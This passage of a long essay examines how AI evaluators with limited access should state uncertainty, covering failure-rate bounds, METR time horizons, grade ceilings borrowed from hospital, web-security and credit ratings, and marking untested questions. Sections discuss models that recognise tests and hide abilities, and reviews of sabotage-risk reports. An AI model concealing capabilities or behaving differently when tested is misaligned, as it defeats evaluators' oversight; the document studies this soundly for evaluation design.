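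The limit also applies only to that team and its methods. Attackers with better tools, or with knowledge of a flaw in a similar model, would find break-ins at a different rate, and the 200 hours of testing don't limit that rate. Even for the same team, the rate is unlikely to stay constant, because obvious weaknesses tend to turn up early, while more elaborate attacks may need days of preparation. A team that had to stop after five days may have spent most of its time preparing. In that case, dividing 3 by the full number of hours would make the result look stronger than it is.

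Calendar time is an especially poor measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, about 1,000 test runs should in theory take around a day, but an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, partly because software breaks and tasks need fixing. Evaluators who use the 3/*T* rule should count only the hours spent attacking a working system.

### What more tests cannot fix

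All these ranges apply to use that resembles the tests. An evaluator with limited access often can't reach some of the use that matters, such as a company's agent product or conversations that last for weeks. Let *s* be the share of relevant use that the evaluator couldn't reach, and let *p* be the failure rate in the rest. The unreachable part might never fail or always fail, so the overall failure rate lies between

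(1 − *s*)*p* and (1 − *s*)*p* + *s*.

Suppose the evaluator couldn't reach 20% of use and found no failures in 300 independent tests of the rest, so *p* is at most 1%. The lower bound is zero, because *p* may be zero. The upper bound is (80% × 1%) + 20% = 20.8%. It would fall to 20.08% with 3,000 tests without a failure, and would still be 20% with an unlimited number. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the missing access, and more prompts of the same kind wouldn't reduce that part.

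The economist Charles Manski developed the theory behind bounds like these, known as partial identification. A quantity is partially identified when even unlimited data of the available kind would narrow it only to a range. Manski's *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003) starts with missing outcomes, such as the answers of people who don't respond to a survey, and separates what a larger sample could settle from what it could not. In an access-limited evaluation, the use that evaluators can't reach corresponds to those missing answers.

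Assumptions about the unreachable part can narrow the range, but each needs its own support. The following figures continue the example, with *s* = 20% and *p* at most 1%.

| Assumption about the unreachable 20% | Upper bound on the overall failure rate | What could support it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8% | No support needed |
| It fails at most 30% of the time | 6.8% | Tests of the same product running an earlier, similar model |
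| It fails at most five times as often as the tested part | 1.8% | Results for other models in which evaluators tested both parts |
| It fails as often as the tested part | 1% | A random choice of which use to test |

Some assumptions raise the lower bound instead. If the evaluator had measured a 5% failure rate in the tested part, the range without assumptions would be 4% to 24%. An evaluator with good reason to think the unreachable part is no safer than the rest could raise the lower bound to 5%, but the upper bound would stay at 24%.

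In *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, Manski restates his Law of Decreasing Credibility, which holds that the more an analyst assumes, the less believable the conclusion. The bottom row of the table is the most precise and the hardest to defend. Its assumption would be reasonable if the evaluator had chosen at random which 80% of use to test, but the developer usually decides what an evaluator can reach, and may withhold a product precisely because it is new or unfinished. *Inference with imputed data* warns that no specific assumption provides a realistic general solution to missing data. An evaluator could publish several rows of such a table instead of a single narrow range, so that readers can see the assumptions and stop at the strongest one they accept.

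The value of *s* can be uncertain too. Developers know how customers use their products, but an evaluator working through an interface may have to guess. If the unreachable share could be anywhere from 10% to 30%, the upper bound without further assumptions ranges from 10.9% to 30.7%, and the report should give the higher figure. Asking the developer for a breakdown of use might narrow the range more than another week of testing would.

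An average failure rate over all use is also the wrong measure when someone is deliberately attacking the model. A person who wants help with a weapon will look for the weakest point, which may be the part nobody tested. The relevant failure rate is then the rate at that point, and without further assumptions it could be anything from the tested rate up to 100%. The formula with *s* suits failures that people encounter in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice. For deliberate misuse, evaluators should name the untested routes rather than include them in an average.

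### Scores that set only a minimum

Weak elicitation can only lower a capability score, so the range around the score should be one-sided. Suppose a model solves 31 of 50 hacking tasks, which gives a Wilson interval of 48% to 74%. The lower end is evidence about the model, since it shows what the model can do with at least one set of tools and prompts. With better tools, the same model might solve 90% of such tasks, and the 50 results don't rule this out, so the upper end applies only to the set-up tested. An evaluator who had little time for elicitation should therefore write "at least 48% on tasks of this kind" and leave the upper end open.

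If the scoring is faulty, the true figure may be below even the 48% minimum. METR has people review runs that look like cheating before it publishes a score. An evaluator who had no time to do this should say so beside the minimum.

Faults in a test cause the most trouble when evaluators want to show that a model is very reliable. In a METR note on common misreadings of its work, a researcher estimates that measuring success at the 99% level would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of difficulty. The rule of three gives the same number for a 1% failure rate. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible to complete, even a perfect model would score 98%, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that no model reaches 99% on tasks of any length.

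### Measurements that run off the scale

METR's time horizons are the best-known AI measurements to have reached the top of their scale. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure at METR, estimated a horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The measure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long a model can work unsupervised, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

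METR first has skilled professionals do the tasks, or estimates how long they would take. It then runs each model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For the interval around *h*, METR repeatedly draws new samples from its families of related tasks, from the tasks within them and from the model's attempts, and fits the curve again each time. This takes account of related tasks in the way Miller recommends, but it can only draw on tasks that METR already has.

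To locate the halfway point well, METR needs tasks that the model mostly fails as well as tasks it mostly completes. Early in 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its set of about 230 tasks contained none longer than 30 hours. The intervals had become very wide. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 66-hour upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task in the set, so it came from extending the curve past the data.

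Near the end of the scale, the results also depended heavily on how METR analysed them. In one check, it replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with a perfect record. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The few failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve, which pushed its halfway point further out. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to just over 7 hours, and allowing for errors in the human times cut it by roughly 25–40%. Most of these alternative estimates fell inside the published interval, mainly because it was so wide.

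A larger set of tasks would not correct a consistent error in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that including random uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% under every variation, because an error that affects all models alike mostly cancels out of the trend. The trend is therefore more certain than any single horizon, but readers assessing a particular model need to know its horizon.

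Equal steps on the scale don't represent equal gains in difficulty either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An interval that looks wide in hours may therefore cover a small range of ability, or the reverse. Fithian recommends interpreting time horizons alongside plots of how well human time predicts the models' success.

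METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR added the result to its public chart in May with the warning "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

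METR reported "at least 16 hours" because its estimate had reached the point where its tasks no longer measured reliably. The phrase doesn't rule out a shorter horizon, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours. A fuller wording would be "beyond our reliable range, which ends at 16 hours; sampling error alone would allow a horizon as low as 8.5 hours". The upper end of 55 hours deserves little weight. The interval is proportionally narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this isn't evidence of a better measurement, because resampling the existing tasks can't show how a model would do on longer ones.

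The evaluation was also limited by the version tested. Alexander Barry pointed out in an online comment that METR used an early checkpoint, which seems to have been notably less capable than the model Anthropic launched on 7 April. If so, the result probably understates the launched model's capabilities, and no interval around the early version's score would correct for that.

METR has since added new tasks, including some that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. The full title of its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take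 a person about a working week. The 16-hour limit applied to METR's old tasks, so it does not show the limit of what AI systems can do or reflect METR's latest work.

Longer tasks don't solve the whole problem, because METR can score most of its tasks automatically and much real research has no automatic score. For the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then judged. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A week-long horizon on checkable tasks is therefore a minimum only for that kind of work, and not for how well the same model would choose a research direction, which AI research also requires.

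### Ranges for concealment and test-awareness

An evaluator could in principle test the missing products and long tasks. A model that recognises a test and behaves differently is harder to allow for, because its good behaviour looks like ordinary good results in the data. Such a model also undermines the assumption that the tests are independent. Kaur notes that if a model adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is under test, all the tests together can't provide more evidence than that one strategy reveals. For example, a model with a policy of refusing during tests would refuse every prompt, whether there were three or 300.

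In an example with invented numbers, an evaluator starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a dangerous task. Of those 50 percentage points, 5 are for the possibility that the model has the ability but would hide it. The tests would reveal the ability in any model that isn't hiding it, and they find nothing. This rules out 45 of the original 100 points and leaves 55, of which 50 are for a model without the ability and 5 are for a model hiding it. The chance that the model has the ability is now 5/55, or about 9%.

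The tests were still worth running, since they cut the probability from 50% to 9%. But repeating them would not lower it further, and the 9% depends entirely on the evaluator's starting guess. It would have been 2% if the evaluator had allowed 1 percentage point for concealment, and 29% if the evaluator had allowed 20.

Critics can reasonably object that no data supports a range of 2% to 29%. Researchers can test a method for calculating sampling intervals by simulating thousands of evaluations, as Bowyer and colleagues did, and counting how often the intervals contain the true value, but they can't test a guess about concealment this way. Another evaluator might choose a very different range from the same results, and one who hopes to work with the developer again could choose a range that flatters the developer. If such a range appears in a table beside ordinary intervals, readers are likely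 to trust it as much as the others (the evidence on how people misread intervals comes later).

An evaluator who publishes only the sampling interval is still making a guess about concealment, because leaving it out in effect sets its chance at zero, and no data support that figure either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistical paper on events that have not yet occurred, argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative". It recommends using all the available information and showing the full uncertainty, because a deliberately cautious limit can lead to bad decisions when people use it in later calculations. The paper covers rare events in general, and its advice is harder to follow for concealment. More test results would gradually correct a poor guess about an ordinary failure rate, but they may never correct one about a model that hides its abilities.

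An evaluator can better answer the objection by labelling the range "expert-judged", putting it on a separate line from the sampling interval, and stating who made the judgement and why. Several people should give their figures independently, preferably before they see the test results, and the report should print each person's figure. If three evaluators put the chance of concealment at 1%, 5% and 20%, reporting only the average of about 9% would hide useful information about how much they disagree.

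Labels can easily get lost when other people repeat the figures. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speed-up at Anthropic depended on how its staff read ambiguous evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz gives the range as "CI ~1.3x-3x". Many readers will take "CI" to mean a confidence interval from sampling, but a larger sample would not have settled how to interpret the evidence. People would be more likely to keep the label if it were part of the figure, as in "a judged range of 1.3 to 3 times".

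Evaluators can also express the judgement in words. METR (2026) did so in its summary of a pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, for which it had interface access and some information from Anthropic. It wrote that it was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. This wording avoids false precision, but one reader may take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 30%, and a company deciding whether to release a model might act differently on those two figures. An honestly labelled number would be more useful, provided the evaluators have one in mind.

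Evidence from a model's internal activity can replace part of the guesswork. Anthropic's tool for translating that activity detected suspicion of being tested on 26% of a standard set of programming problems. If an evaluator with such a tool saw the same proportion in 300 safety tests with no failures, they could set aside the 78 runs where it detected suspicion and apply the rule of three to the other 222. This would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.4%. An evaluator with only black-box access couldn't make this adjustment. It also assumes that the tool detects all suspicion and that the remaining tests resemble real use.

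When evaluators later get better access, they can also check the ranges they set by judgment. METR, for example, recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, working through the interface. It later assessed the same version, called "Model 3 Early", inside Anthropic, with far more internal information. If evaluators wrote down a numerical range at the first stage and scored it at the second, a few dozen such pairs would show readers how often the ranges had been too narrow.

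## Putting a ceiling on the grade

Uncertainty ranges suit readers who have time to study them. Many rating schemes publish only a letter or a number of stars, and the people who run such a scheme can allow for limited access with a grade cap. The published grade is then

*G* = min(*T*, *K*),

where *T* is the grade the test results earned, *K* is the ceiling for the evaluator's level of access, and min means the lower of the two. Suppose the ceiling is B for a five-day test through an interface. A model that earned an A receives a B. A model that earned a C keeps its C, since it was already below the ceiling.

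Either a fault cap or an evidence cap can lower a grade from an A to a B. A fault cap applies when the evaluator found something bad, regardless of access, and stops good results elsewhere from outweighing the fault. If the evaluator saw too little, an evidence cap stops an absence of findings from counting as a pass and, unlike a fault cap, calls for a better test.

### Fault caps in Medicare's star ratings

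The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the US agency that runs the Medicare health insurance programme, rates hospitals from one to five stars. The 2026 ratings combined 52 measures in five groups. One group, safety of care, had eight measures, mostly of infections caught in hospital, and normally made up 22% of the score. A hospital could therefore do badly on safety and still earn five stars. To prevent this, CMS introduced a four-star cap for hospitals in the lowest-scoring quarter on safety (*Calendar Year 2026 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)*, 2025).

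The ceiling lowered the ratings of only 15 hospitals out of 3,203, according to CMS's *Overall Hospital Quality Star Ratings* (2026). The agency does not publicly mark which ones, so a patient choosing where to have an operation sees four stars whether the hospital's rating was capped or its score fell in the four-star range. A hospital can find out if it was capped by checking whether its score falls in the five-star range, and a researcher could work out the safety rankings from the agency's published code and data.

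Scarce information lifts this fault cap, whereas it would trigger an evidence cap. The fault cap applies only to hospitals with at least three safety measures, because CMS wanted any reduction to rest on reliable measurement. If a hospital has none, the other groups count for more (each 22% share becomes about 28%), and it can still receive five stars. CMS says that hospitals generally can't choose which measures count, which makes the exemption hard to exploit. AI developers have more control over what outsiders see, so a similar exemption would reward them for withholding whatever might reveal a fault.

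The hospital ceiling also depends on how hospitals rank against each other. It always applies to the lowest quarter of hospitals with enough safety measures, and the agency accepts that a hospital could improve overall and still lose a star. A ceiling for AI evaluations should depend on fixed conditions, such as the number of days or the type of access. Otherwise a model's grade could fall just because other developers had become more open.

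In 2027 a broader penalty replaces the ceiling. Hospitals in the lowest quarter on safety will lose one star whatever their rating, though none can drop below one star. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* gives the agency's estimates, based on 2024 data, that the ceiling would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the deduction would have lowered 459. One of the agency's stated aims was to apply the safety standard to more than a few five-star hospitals.

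Medicare's nursing-home ratings show that capping one part of a rating may not keep the overall rating low. Under the rules in CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023), a home could get no more than two stars for health inspections if inspectors had recently found that abuse harmed a resident, or had repeatedly found abuse with the potential for harm. According to Texas HHS's *About Nursing Home Compare*, the overall rating starts from the inspection rating, and a home can gain one star for staffing and another for its quality measures. A home with a recent finding of harmful abuse could therefore still have four stars overall. Similarly, an evaluator who caps only the cybersecurity part of an AI model's grade could still give the model a high overall grade.

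Unlike the hospital ceiling, this one came with a visible explanation, an open palm in a red circle next to the home's name, according to JD Supra's *CMS to Include Warning Icon on Nursing Home Compare*. The icon and the ceiling were both removed at the first monthly update after the home stopped meeting the criteria. The agency once capped the overall rating of another group, the "special focus" homes with serious quality problems, at three stars. That is the middle of the scale, which seems generous for homes under special scrutiny. In 2019 the agency decided to hide the stars of these roughly 90 homes and show an icon instead, according to AAPC's *Ratings and Reputation*.

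### Grading web servers from outside

SSL Labs, a free online service, grades how securely a web server encrypts its connections. It connects to the server over the internet, much as a browser would, so its access resembles that of an AI evaluator who can use a model only through an interface. Even so, its ceilings are fault caps, set by the faults it finds. Ristic (2013), who created the service, capped the grade at B for servers vulnerable to either of two known attacks and gave an automatic F for more serious faults, such as allowing SSL 2.0, an obsolete encryption protocol. He also stopped showing the score out of 100 to focus attention on the letter grade.

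The ceilings have tightened over time. In January 2014, Ristic (2014), in *SSL Labs*, introduced a ceiling of B for servers without TLS 1.2, then the newest version of the encryption protocol. Only about 20% of servers supported it, so the rest could no longer get an A. That December, Ristic (2014) capped servers that supported RC4, an ageing cipher, at B. Qualys' *Announcing SSL Labs Grading Changes for 2017* (2016) then gave notice of a ceiling of C for every server that still supported RC4, even if modern browsers never used it there. Because a server's grade could fall without any change to the server, the grade needs a date. So would an AI grade whose ceiling depended on what evaluators normally get to see.

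SSL Labs does not need an evidence cap because it grades how a server encrypts connections with outsiders, and an outsider can test most of that. An A does not cover the software behind the connection or how the company stores passwords. AI evaluators could sometimes avoid a ceiling in the same way, by grading a narrower claim. Someone with access only to a public interface can fairly grade how often a chatbot refuses a published list of harmful requests, but has much less basis for grading whether the underlying model is safe.

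Even then, two tests that share a grading guide may give the same server different letters. Qualys' *Grades Calculation Process* explains this for Certificate View, another of the company's products. SSL Labs simulates browsers and may overlook a weak cipher if no browser would use it, and Certificate View grades may differ on this point. Certificate View is also more lenient on some faults. For example, it does not lower the grade for a revoked certificate, while SSL Labs gives an F. Someone comparing one server's SSL Labs grade with another's Certificate View grade could easily mistake a difference between the tests for a difference between the servers.

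### Credit ratings from public information

Credit ratings are a closer parallel to access-limited evaluations, because an agency sees much more of some borrowers than of others. Many borrowers ask for a rating, pay for it and show the agency's analysts confidential material, but agencies also rate some borrowers who never asked. S&P added the subscript "pi" to ratings that its analysts based on published accounts and other public information, without in-depth meetings with management. For years it also generally left out of these ratings the plus and minus signs that refine its ordinary ones, so the ratings based on less evidence used a coarser scale.

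The subscript labels access but doesn't cap the grade. Borrowers still complained that agencies rated them too low when they hadn't asked for a rating. Poon, in *Are unsolicited credit ratings biased downward?*, examined S&P's ratings of 265 firms in 15 countries from 1998 to 2000. The unsolicited ratings were lower, but the firms that received them were also financially weaker. Poon and Firth (2005), in *Are Unsolicited Credit Ratings Lower?*, also found lower unsolicited ratings in a sample of 1,060 bank ratings. A simple comparison can't show whether the gap came from the banks being weaker or from the agency having less information.

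Van Roy (2013), in *Is There a Difference Between Solicited and Unsolicited Bank Ratings*, tried to separate the two explanations by controlling for differences in the banks' observable characteristics. A 2006 version used banks rated by Fitch, and the published paper added a sample rated by S&P. Unsolicited ratings still tended to be lower, and better banks' greater willingness to ask for a rating did not seem to explain this. Van Roy concluded that the ratings were lower because they relied on public information, and so depended on how much of it was available. If that is right, readers can't correct for the gap by adding a fixed amount to every unsolicited rating.

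Commercial pressure could also explain the lower ratings. Agencies earn fees from borrowers who request ratings, which gives them a reason to be harsh with the others or generous to their customers. Van Roy's link to public information fits caution better than commercial pressure, since an agency seeking fees would have little reason to spare the banks that publish more. But none of these comparisons shows that unsolicited ratings are too low. To show that, researchers would need to test whether, among borrowers with the same rating, those with unsolicited ratings default less often.

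The bank studies also suggest a risk of counting limited information twice. If analysts have already lowered a bank's rating because they knew little about it, a reader who sees "pi" and discounts the rating again will be too pessimistic. An AI evaluator who publishes a grade beside an access label should therefore say whether the grade already accounts for the limited access.

A credit analyst who can't see a bank's loan book can assume the worst and choose a lower letter grade. AI evaluators have a harder task in this respect, because a test score isn't automatically adjusted for limited access. If a model passes every test in a short evaluation, its score is perfect unless the evaluator or the scheme's rules lower it.

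### GRADE and the certainty of medical evidence

Medical reviewers limit the certainty they state in a result without changing the result. Their most widely used method is GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which the World Health Organization uses for its guidelines. Reviewers first estimate an effect, for instance that a drug cuts the risk of a stroke by 30%. They then rate their certainty in that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low, with a separate rating for each outcome that matters to patients.

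Randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the drug, start with a high rating. Observational studies, which compare people who took the drug with people who didn't, traditionally start with a low one because the two groups may differ in other ways. Reviewers can lower a rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise the rating of observational studies, usually because the effect is very large, but also because it grows with the dose or because likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

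"Low" is therefore a starting point that reviewers can raise. Newer GRADE guidance even lets observational studies start at "high" if reviewers use a detailed tool to assess their biases, though most still end up at "low" after reviewers account for differences between the groups. Reviewers use study design as a quick substitute for assessing how a study might have gone wrong, and they can drop it when they have assessed that directly. Access level plays a similar role in an AI evaluation, so an evaluator with a strong argument that an interface was enough for a particular question should be able to make it.

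None of these ratings changes the estimated effect. If observational studies indicate a 30% reduction in strokes, the reviewers report a 30% reduction with low certainty. They would have no grounds for reporting 10% just because the studies were observational. A cap on a safety grade does adjust the result in this way, so it needs its own justification.

### Arguments for a ceiling

One reason to cap the grade is that a top grade means less when the evaluator had limited access. Suppose 30 out of 100 models have a serious hidden fault. An evaluator with deep access finds the fault in 90% of the faulty models. Three faulty models then pass along with the 70 sound ones, so a model that passed has a 3/73 chance of having the fault, or about 4%. With only five days and an interface, the evaluator finds the fault in 30% of the faulty models. Now 21 faulty models pass, and the chance rises to 21/91,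 or about 23%.

Now suppose an A means at most a 5% chance of a serious fault, and a B at most 25%. The five-day test can't justify an A, even if the model passes everything, but it can justify a B. The ceiling follows from what the letters mean. More generally, if a share *q* of models have the fault and the top grade allows a remaining chance of *a*, the test must find the fault with a probability of at least

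(*q* − *a*) / (*q*(1 − *a*)).

In the example, this is about 88%. Evaluators rarely know how often their tests find a fault, but they could estimate it by planting faults in practice models and asking colleagues to find them with different levels of access.

A single ceiling for all black-box work would be crude. By the same calculation, if only 6 in 100 models had the fault, a clean five-day test would leave about a 4% chance that the model had it, and an A would be fair. The access an evaluator needs also varies with the question, so the ceiling should depend on both the question and how common the fault is.

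A ceiling also works when people quote the grade without its qualifiers. A headline can shorten "BBBpi" to "BBB", and a company whose report says "A, five days, interface only" can put only the A on its website. If the scheme has lowered the grade to a B, the company has no A to quote. Readers who see only the B may not learn the reason for it, but they won't mistake a brief test for a thorough one with excellent results.

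Ceilings can also encourage the organisations being graded to give evaluators more access. Ristic wrote that the 2014 changes to SSL Labs were partly meant to "nudge site operators to improve their configurations". Nearly all large websites now support TLS 1.2, although pressure from browser makers and industry rules probably mattered more than the letter grade. If a scheme promised to lift its ceiling when evaluators received the chain of thought or a version without refusal training, developers would have a concrete reason to supply them.

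That incentive is weaker than it looks. A website owner who switches on TLS 1.2 removes the ceiling and risks almost nothing. A developer who grants deeper access takes on security risks, and the evaluator may find something. Suppose a model has a capped B, and deeper testing would give it either an A or a C. If each letter is worth the same amount to the developer, opening up pays only when the chance of an A is above one half. A developer who already suspects a fault would do better to keep the B. A ceiling of C would remove this temptation in most cases, at the cost of making many sound models look mediocre. (Giving low scores specifically for refusing to disclose is a different policy, with its own section below.)

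### Arguments against a ceiling

The simplest objection to a cap is that readers can't tell a capped A from an earned B. The 15 capped hospitals look the same as those that earned four stars, and a B for an AI model would be just as ambiguous. The evaluator can print both grades, as in "B, capped for limited access; the tests alone would have given an A". This warns readers, as the red palm warned people choosing a nursing home. But it also puts the A back in print, and the company will want to quote that grade.

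Ceilings also make it hard to compare models. Most outside testing of AI models still takes place through an interface, so a ceiling of B for such access would give a B to every model that did well. A buyer couldn't tell those models apart by grade, even if their detailed results differed greatly. SSL Labs had a similar problem when its TLS 1.2 rule kept four in five servers from getting an A, but server owners could upgrade and retest the same day.

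A cap can also be unfair, because it can lower a developer's grade for the evaluator's limits. The five days may have been all that the developer offered, all that the evaluator could staff, or all that remained after the evaluator's software broke. If the limit was staffing, a developer who had offered a month of deep access would get the same capped grade as one who had offered almost nothing, which would remove the incentive to offer more. The report should at least state who caused the shortage, as in "capped at B because the evaluator used five of the twenty days offered".

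A ceiling that depended only on access to the model would also favour developers who publish their weights, since anyone can inspect and modify those models, which makes them easier to evaluate. But published weights let anyone remove the model's safeguards, so a scheme that raised the ceiling for open models should count that risk elsewhere in the grade.

The most serious objection to a ceiling is that it corrects only the grades above it. With limited access, evaluators miss faults in bad models as well as good ones, so a model that deserves a D may receive a C. In the following invented example, a short test misses enough faults to raise every grade by one star, up to the maximum of five.

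| Grade the model deserves | Grade from the short test | After a ceiling of four stars | After deducting one star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The ceiling corrects the grade of only the model that deserves four stars. It takes a star from the best model and leaves the three worst with one star too many, so models that deserve three, four and five stars all end up with four. A deduction gives every model except the best one the right grade. It also changes more grades in the hospital data, where it would have changed 459 ratings, compared with 14 for the ceiling.

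The deduction works well in the table only because the short test overrates every model by exactly one star. In practice the error will vary. A model that failed obvious tests may already have the low grade it deserves, and taking off another star would penalize it for faults that nobody has reason to suspect. Medicare's deduction avoids this problem because it is based on poor safety results. A deduction for limited evidence would need an estimate of how much the test missed, which requires the same difficult assumptions as an uncertainty range.

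Defenders of ceilings can reply that inflated low grades do less harm than inflated high ones. Nobody is likely to release a dangerous model because it received a C instead of a D, whereas an undeserved A might persuade a hospital or a government to rely on one. This argument is reasonable if buyers treat an A as the pass mark, but if the pass mark is a C, a ceiling above that doesn't change which models pass. The people who set the ceiling should therefore check how buyers use the grades before choosing it.

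### Capping the certainty instead

An evaluator could follow GRADE and cap the certainty it states rather than the grade. The model that passed every test in five days would then receive "A on the tests we ran, low certainty" instead of a capped B. A model with moderate faults after two months of deep access would receive "B, high certainty". A buyer could tell the two apart and would know what to ask for next. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose already work somewhat like this, since an auditor with a few weeks and access through an interface can't claim more than the lowest level.

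The ceiling on certainty should apply to each claim separately. Limited access weakens the claim that a model lacks an ability much more than the claim that it has one. A single "low certainty" rating for the whole evaluation would therefore make a demonstrated danger seem doubtful. A capped safety grade mostly avoids this problem, because a serious finding usually lowers the grade below the ceiling anyway.

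AI evaluators also need to add the likely direction of error to GRADE's wording. In medicine, low certainty means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate, in either direction. An access-limited evaluation is more likely to understate danger than to overstate it, so "low certainty, and more likely to be too favourable than too harsh" is more accurate than "low certainty" alone.

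The weakness of a certainty rating is that people can drop it and quote only the A. Even readers who see "A, low certainty" may take it as a good grade with a routine disclaimer, or as a hint that something is wrong. Experiments are needed to show how readers respond to labels for the quality of evidence. Until AI evaluators have that evidence, a capped grade is the safer choice for a public list where most people will see only a single letter.

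Buyers and regulators who read the full report can apply a ceiling themselves. A hospital might require an A with at least moderate certainty for software that advises on drug doses, but accept an A with low certainty for software that drafts appointment letters. The evaluator would not need to guess how the grade will be used or change it for each use. GRADE allows the same flexibility by separating the certainty of evidence from the strength of a recommendation. Guideline panels usually avoid strong recommendations when certainty is low, but they can make one if, for example, a treatment might save a patient whose life is in danger.

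## Marking what was not assessed and when to give no conclusion

A grade cap or certainty rating adjusts an existing result. When the evaluator has no result for a question, the report needs to mark that question as not assessed.

If missing evidence is not marked as missing, it can be mistaken for a result. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic summarised a survey of how its staff used its models. METR found that the company had counted one missing response to a question as negative, and rated this a significant issue. In its updated review, which allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, METR had no complaint about how the company presented the available evidence.

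### What an entry contains

An entry should name a question narrow enough for someone else to answer. "Cybersecurity: limited testing" is too broad. The entry then gives the question's status, the reason for the gap and the conclusion that might change if someone filled it. The three entries below are invented.

| Question | Status | Reason | Conclusion that could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model break into a company network without human help? | Untested | The evaluator's test network was not ready within the five days | "Low risk of serious cyberattacks" |
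| Does the model refuse harmful requests in languages other than English? | Partly tested: French and Hindi only | The evaluator had no other speakers on staff | "Refuses nearly all harmful requests" |
| Did training discourage the model from writing down bad intentions? | Tested, but withheld from publication | The developer redacted its training details | "Staff would notice if the model planned sabotage" |

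"Partly tested" needs the detail after the colon, because readers will otherwise assume the coverage they hoped for. "Withheld", unlike the other two labels, means that the evaluator knows the answer and has used it, so the gap limits what readers can check but not what the evaluator could conclude.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) has a good example of withheld evidence. In the risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage people's work in ways that later led to a catastrophe. METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" to confirm assumptions its assessment would depend on. Anthropic filled it in, but METR could not publish the answers, so it described the process and printed the checklist so that readers could at least see what it had asked.

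Evaluators also hold evidence back. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) drew partly on preliminary results from several of its own unreleased evaluations. Evaluators have good reason to keep tests private, since a developer could train a model on published ones, but the results they withhold need entries too.

The reason matters because readers can use it to work out what would close the gap. More time would close the gap in the first row of the table, another member of staff would close the second, and a change of mind by the developer would close the third. Some gaps cannot yet be closed because nobody has invented a reliable test. Others are outside the agreed subject. For instance, the 2025 sabotage report did not try to cover help with biological weapons, and METR noted this so that nobody would read "low sabotage risk" as "low risk".

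Evaluators are most likely to skip the last column, which takes the most thought. METR asked Anthropic for something similar in 2025, when it recommended that the company identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. METR's own tables partly do this by showing, for each of the company's claims, whether METR agreed and whether the information was adequate. A rating of "sufficient" means at most minor issues. "Non-critical" means at least one significant issue that METR doesn't think affects the report's key conclusion, and "critical" means an issue severe enough to make METR disagree with it.

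METR rated the information sufficient for seven of the nine routes to sabotage that Anthropic considered. It rated the information non-critical for the other two, which were targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning the training data of future models. METR agreed with Anthropic on all nine. Readers can take in these ratings quickly and know where to look if something changes.

Readers learn much less from a general disclaimer. US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British government institutes for testing AI, attached one to their joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1. They called the results preliminary and partial, and warned readers not to take them as a sign of whether any system was safe or appropriate for release. The warning was accurate and makes it harder for a company to present the tests as official approval. But it would fit almost any evaluation, and it wouldn't help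 a reader decide which further test to ask for.

### The auditors' rule for missing evidence

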